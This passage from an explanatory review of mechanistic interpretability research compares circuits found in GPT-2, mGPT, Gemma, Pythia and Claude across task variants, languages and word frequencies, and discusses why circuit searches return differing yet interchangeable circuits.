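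For example, head 9.9, one of the three Name Movers in the 2022 circuit, copies the recipient's name in both groups, but different signals direct its attention in each. Franco and colleagues compared a representative circuit from each group and had a language model describe each signal based on passages where it was strong.

In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". This mechanism can't work in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because the right answer is the first name, "Justin". The signals in that prompt have vaguer descriptions, which refer to parallel and repeated structure.

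Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that head 8.6 helps send the position of the name to avoid. With only two names, avoiding the first leads to the same choice as looking for the second, so the new description is compatible with the old one. But the 2022 experiments averaged over both orders of the names and would not have distinguished between two ways of directing head 9.9.

The descriptions are less well supported than the grouping. In a second check, a language model accepted 63% of the descriptions in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma. Acceptance meant only that a description fitted the strongest examples better than it fitted random text. The account of head 9.9 is also based on only one sentence from each group, and the two sentences come from different templates.

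### The same heads in four languages

Franco and colleagues repeated the analysis on the multilingual model mGPT, with 800 sentences in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model used mostly the same heads and MLP layers in all four languages. But when the researchers compared signals, the circuits split first by the order of the names and then, within each order, by language. The model seems to have some signals that work in every language and others specific to one. Gemma-2 2B also used mostly the same components throughout, but its circuits split by language and not by the order of the names.

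Spanish and Portuguese circuits were the most mixed together. Across the six pairs of languages, the average distance between circuits in mGPT correlated at 0.83 with a measure of how much the languages differ in syntax and at 0.88 with a measure of how distantly they are related. Six pairs are very few, and they aren't independent because they come from just four languages. English is also the only non-Romance language of the four, so the correlations might mostly reflect a gap between English and the rest. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

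The circuit transfers across languages if we compare only its components, but it is partly different in each language if we compare signals. Both descriptions are accurate. Comparing components is enough to predict which heads will matter in Portuguese, but a direction that steers a head in English might not steer it in Portuguese.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method for explaining how a model processes a single prompt. The paper contrasts this with earlier work that looked for a circuit behind a whole task. The method produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly features, such as "Texas" or "say a capital", instead of attention heads and MLP layers.

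To get the features, they train a version of the transcoder, the wide network that imitates an MLP layer. In this version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graph for a given prompt then takes three further steps:

1. Add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce on that prompt, so that the output matches the model's exactly.
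2. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one.

With attention held fixed, the contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is a simple product,

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The contributions add up to the later feature's total input. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the weakest parts. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

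Such a graph is valid only for its own prompt, because another prompt would have different attention weights and correction terms. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moves between positions but not why the model moved it. ACC++, by contrast, explains attention but does not trace through MLP layers. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to cover attention patterns.

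Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to "Austin". To test this path in the model itself, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

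### What one prompt can establish

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in a particular context. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it. They obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that the published cases are a biased sample of what the model does. An experiment such as the one with California confirms that the model uses a path on the prompt about Dallas, but it can't show how often the model uses that path when it answers questions about geography.

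Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt. For the Dallas prompt, the graph had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the path through Texas. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one path to "basketball" depended on features for Jordan and another on the word "sport", which promotes sports in general. Sorting prompts into groups, as Rai and colleagues do, cannot separate mechanisms that operate together on the same prompt.

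Ameisen and colleagues also tried to get beyond single prompts by examining the connections between features directly. These global weights are the same whatever the input. The difficulty is interference, in which unrelated features have strong connections that rarely matter because the features are seldom active together. To filter these out, the researchers multiplied each weight by a factor that reflects how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

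$$w^{\text{adjusted}}_{s\to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; w_{s\to t}.$$

The adjusted connections were easier to interpret. But the averages, written $\mathbb{E}$, come from some collection of text, so the result again depends on the choice of inputs. The researchers also found clear structure in the unadjusted weights when they kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-number addition prompts. Most connections among those features made sense, and together they gave a more general version of the graph for the single sum 36 + 59, though one that still covers only two-number addition.

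Features offer another way to look for shared mechanisms, since the same feature may appear in the graphs for very different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found that some of the addition features were also active in other texts that required adding two numbers. They regard the amount of sharing they detect as a lower bound, because training a transcoder can split one concept into several features. Two prompts may then have different features in their graphs even though the model processes both in the same way.

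## Different circuits with the same function

Rai and colleagues found that circuits for variants of one task often perform badly on each other's prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result when the task and prompt layout are fixed and only word frequency varies. The searches returned different circuits, but these circuits could largely substitute for one another.

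### Copying common and rare words

The task is to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt is a string of random words in three parts:

1. Five words, followed by a sixth that the model will have to copy.
2. Ten unrelated words.
3. The first five words again.

The model should then continue with the sixth word. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the repeated five, so nothing indicates which word to copy.

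Bayat Makou and colleagues used five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, because they could count how often each token occurs in Pythia's public training data. They made four frequency bands of 703 lower-case words each, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency. For each model and condition, they drew new words and searched for a circuit three times using ACDC, which deletes edges one by one, giving 75 circuits in total.

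The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest model did so only 30–67% of the time, so its results are less reliable.

A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the models process rare and common words differently. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words were consistently bigger. In all five models, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap (Jaccard similarity) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Only 27% of a circuit's edges in that model occurred in all five conditions, compared with 74% in the smallest.

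### Running each circuit on the other words

The circuits nevertheless worked almost as well on the other conditions' prompts as on their own:

| Model | Accuracy on the circuit's own condition | Average accuracy on the other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 42% | 39% |
| 160 million | 92% | 90% |
| 410 million | 96% | 95% |
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4 billion | 88% | 86% |

These averages combine two directions of transfer that gave different scores. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7% on the rarer ones. The difference was between 5 and 9 points in the other three models above 70 million parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the bigger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

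They next kept only the edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In the models above 70 million parameters, this shared core recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance, so edges found in only one or two conditions added almost nothing. A stricter core of edges found in all five conditions did much worse, keeping only 14% of the circuits' accuracy in the largest model. If several edges can do the same job and each search keeps a different one, any one of them will seldom appear in all five circuits, even though the model needs at least one.

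The strict core contains the familiar copying procedure, in which previous-token heads pass information to induction heads. In the largest model, the core includes all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the word to be copied.

The study also tests "band-specific" edges, which it defines as edges found in only one condition. It reports that adding them to the strict core helped the other conditions 81–97% as much as the condition they came from. But the reported gains equal the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuits, so the test seems to have added all of each circuit's remaining edges, including many that several conditions share. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about edges unique to one condition.

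Each circuit kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on its own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard this as a side effect of the replacement values, since it disappeared when they used zeros. In the three largest models, however, the circuits could hardly do the task with zeros, so there was almost no advantage to measure. With averages, the advantage in those models was larger, about 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. A small real difference between the bands is still possible.

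### Swapping internal states

If the models represented rare and common words in different formats, later layers might not be able to use a state taken from the other kind of prompt. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from a prompt in another band. At the best layer, the four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 points.

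This test is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. The best layer for the swap was the last one in three of the five models and the third from last in the other two. By then the model has probably retrieved the answer. The swap therefore shows that the last steps treat rare and common words alike, but not that the model finds them the same way.

Word frequency did affect how early the answer appeared. The logit lens, applied after each layer, showed that predictions settled about 61–72% of the way through the model for common words and 78–90% for rare ones. The study did not find the cause.

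### Keeping selected edges or whole components

The result depends on testing exactly the edges the search selected, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call edge-level evaluation. Much of the earlier work used a looser, source-level test, which keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit.

By a hand count, a head in the first layer of the largest Pythia model has 392 outgoing edges. If the circuit includes one of them, the source-level test keeps the other 391 as well. For the strict core in that model, using the source-level test raised accuracy by 85 points, from about 12% to about 97%. In the smallest model, it raised accuracy by 22 points.

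A source-level test can therefore make an incomplete circuit look complete. It also can't distinguish two circuits that select different edges from the same components, because it runs the same set of edges for both. Miller and colleagues' retest of the Mary-and-John circuit showed that keeping more edges doesn't always raise a score. Some edges may work against the right answer.

### A model with two known routes

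High transfer would mean little if the tests could not detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the earlier text and answer from a memorised table.

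Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP layers did the reverse. The researchers could then be confident that the two rules used different parts, and they ran the same circuit search on those six:

| | Same rule, different draws | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of edges | 0.79 | 0.21 |
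| Accuracy of one circuit on the other's prompts | 99.9% | 57.7% |

The score compares the answers the two rules give, so guessing would get about 50%. The method clearly detects a difference of this kind, but one rule depends on attention heads and the other on MLP layers, which is about as different as two mechanisms in a transformer can be. The control does not show that the method would distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their heads.

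### Agreement between subject and verb

A smaller replication tested the same five models on choosing "is" or "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. The main comparison used three bands of words matched for length. Circuits lost between 0.2 and 1.9 points on average when tested on another band's words, and the loss was statistically significant only in the 410-million-parameter model. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

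In this task, the circuits for rare words were not consistently bigger, and the difference between the two directions of transfer reversed in four of the five models, which supports the explanation based on size. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches on one band, so most of the variation in this task seems to come from the search.

Both tasks are simple, and all the models belong to one family. The copying tests could also have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. The search keeps or deletes an edge at every position at once, so if a model used the same edge at different positions for rare and common words, the two circuits would look the same and transfer perfectly. Bayat Makou and colleagues also did not test for differences in the features inside a component.

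### Why a search returns one of many circuits

Suppose a model has two routes to the answer, A and B, and either is enough. If ACDC tests A first, it deletes A, because B still gives the answer. It then keeps B, which is now essential. If it tests B first, it deletes B and keeps A. Both circuits are faithful, but they share no edges.

Small differences between prompts can also produce different circuits. Suppose ACDC deletes an edge if removing it raises the divergence from the full model by less than 0.0010. An edge whose removal raises the divergence by 0.0009 on common words and 0.0011 on rare ones will appear only in the circuit for rare words, though it does nearly the same thing in both cases. In Pythia, most edges found in only one condition were close to or beyond the cutoff when Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked them by a different method, EAP-IG.

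Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit and 608 appeared in at least one.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied another source of variation, the sample of prompts. For the same task and model, they calculated the exact effect of every edge on every prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its average effect. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the faster gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

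Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but an edge near the cutoff can still fall on the wrong side of it. Suppose the cutoff is 1.00 and an edge's true average effect is 1.03. If the standard deviation of its effect across prompts is half the average, the mean over 100 prompts has a typical error of about 0.05, and the edge falls below the cutoff in more than a quarter of samples. If the standard deviation equals the average, the edge falls below the cutoff in almost 40% of samples.

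Méloux and colleagues sampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each sample. Across three tasks and three models, the circuits from two samples had an average overlap of 0.56, close to the 0.58 that Rai and colleagues found for two halves of one variant. Newly generated sets of prompts gave a higher overlap, 0.79. Sampling with replacement leaves out over a third of the original prompts each time, which may explain the lower overlap.

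Some of these circuits matched the full model poorly. In the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, different settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges for the Mary-and-John task, all of which disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Their variety shows that the search is unstable, but doesn't show that the model has many good circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how much a circuit changes when the prompts are redrawn. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them find.

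### Counting every circuit in a small network

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can do so for a network with a handful of neurons. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

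They then asked what each circuit computes by looking for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each neuron's activity. Each circuit had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000, most of which contradict one another. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. This didn't single out one explanation either, because both algorithms fitted perfectly and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons.

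The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell as the network learned more tasks at once, up to four, perhaps because the extra tasks left less spare capacity.

For these networks, the criteria do not single out one explanation. This result may exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so many circuits can pass, and a varied set of prompts would rule out more of them. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

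### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2 small. They trained a search to find a small set of edges that does the Mary-and-John task when all the others are replaced with zeros, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges. The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289, but they shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both chose the right name every time. Over 20 runs, the circuits used 7,382 different edges, and 11 of these appeared in every circuit.

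It is less clear that GPT-2 contains two independent mechanisms. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's edges remained. So either the second circuit depends on the edges it shares with the first, or other parts of the model interfere with it when it isn't running alone.

The smallest circuit they found raises the same doubt. It has only three edges: from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time, yet head 10.7 is the copy suppression head, which normally makes the right answer less likely.

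Zero ablation probably explains why the head helps here. Its queries and keys receive only zeros, so it should attend to all positions equally. It lowers the logit of every word it attends to, and "John" occurs twice, so it lowers the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary". If this is right, the circuit gets the answer by a procedure that the full model doesn't use. High accuracy with everything else set to zero shows that a subgraph *can* do the task, but not that the model does it that way.

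Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, several faithful circuits with little overlap must exist. If each edge adds roughly a fixed amount to the output, different sets of edges can have nearly the same sum, just as 1 + 4 equals 2 + 3. The number of possible sets doubles with each additional edge, so near matches become unavoidable in a large model. A circuit whose sum nearly matches still gives the right answer, as long as that answer leads by a clear margin.

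Experiments that leave the rest of the model running also give evidence of interchangeable parts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used questions that require two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Patching 12 neurons with their values from the first step's question usually changed the model's preferred answer to "France". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. The effects carried over to rewordings of the same question but were much weaker on other questions.

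### Changing the words and changing the sentence

The two results from 2026 both imply that comparing edges alone does not provide evidence about mechanisms. Overlap can depend more on the search method than on the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers. Circuits found for the same task by EAP-IG and another gradient method had an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Overlap can also be misleading because the shared parts may be ones that every task needs. With EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit did.

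Both Bayat Makou and colleagues and Rai and colleagues therefore judge a circuit by running it on the other condition's prompts, but they changed very different things. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the rule and every position the same, so the model can find the answer by the same steps. Asking about the eighth box instead of the first, or replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y", may let the model use a shortcut or force it to use information it did not need before. The results agree on copying tasks, since Rai and colleagues' circuits for sequence completion always transferred.

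The groups also define failure differently. Rai and colleagues compare a visiting circuit with the circuit made for the test prompts, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly compare a circuit with its own performance at home. In one of their additional tests, they removed the ten unrelated words from the copying prompts for the 160-million-parameter model:

| Circuit found on | Accuracy on short prompts | Accuracy on standard prompts |
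|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Standard prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |

The short-prompt circuit loses only 2.3 points when tested on standard prompts, so it transfers well by the second comparison. But it scores 12 points lower on those prompts than the circuit made for them, which would probably count as a failure by the first comparison. The common-word circuits that scored 71.7% on rare words might fail in the same way. Like the failure of Qwen's three-box circuit, some of Rai and colleagues' other one-way failures may therefore reflect a weaker circuit.

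In the seven pairs that failed in both directions, each circuit beats the other on its own prompts, so the failures can't be explained by one circuit being weaker overall. Chance differences between searches could still explain them, since Rai and colleagues ran only one search per variant. The Pythia results make this less likely. Circuits from repeated searches on the same band, when tested on each other's prompts, had accuracies within 2% of each other's on average, even where they shared only about a quarter of their edges. But those searches used ACDC on a copying task. Repeating the EAP-IG search several times for "Person X" and for ordinary names, and testing every circuit on both, would show whether the failures persist.
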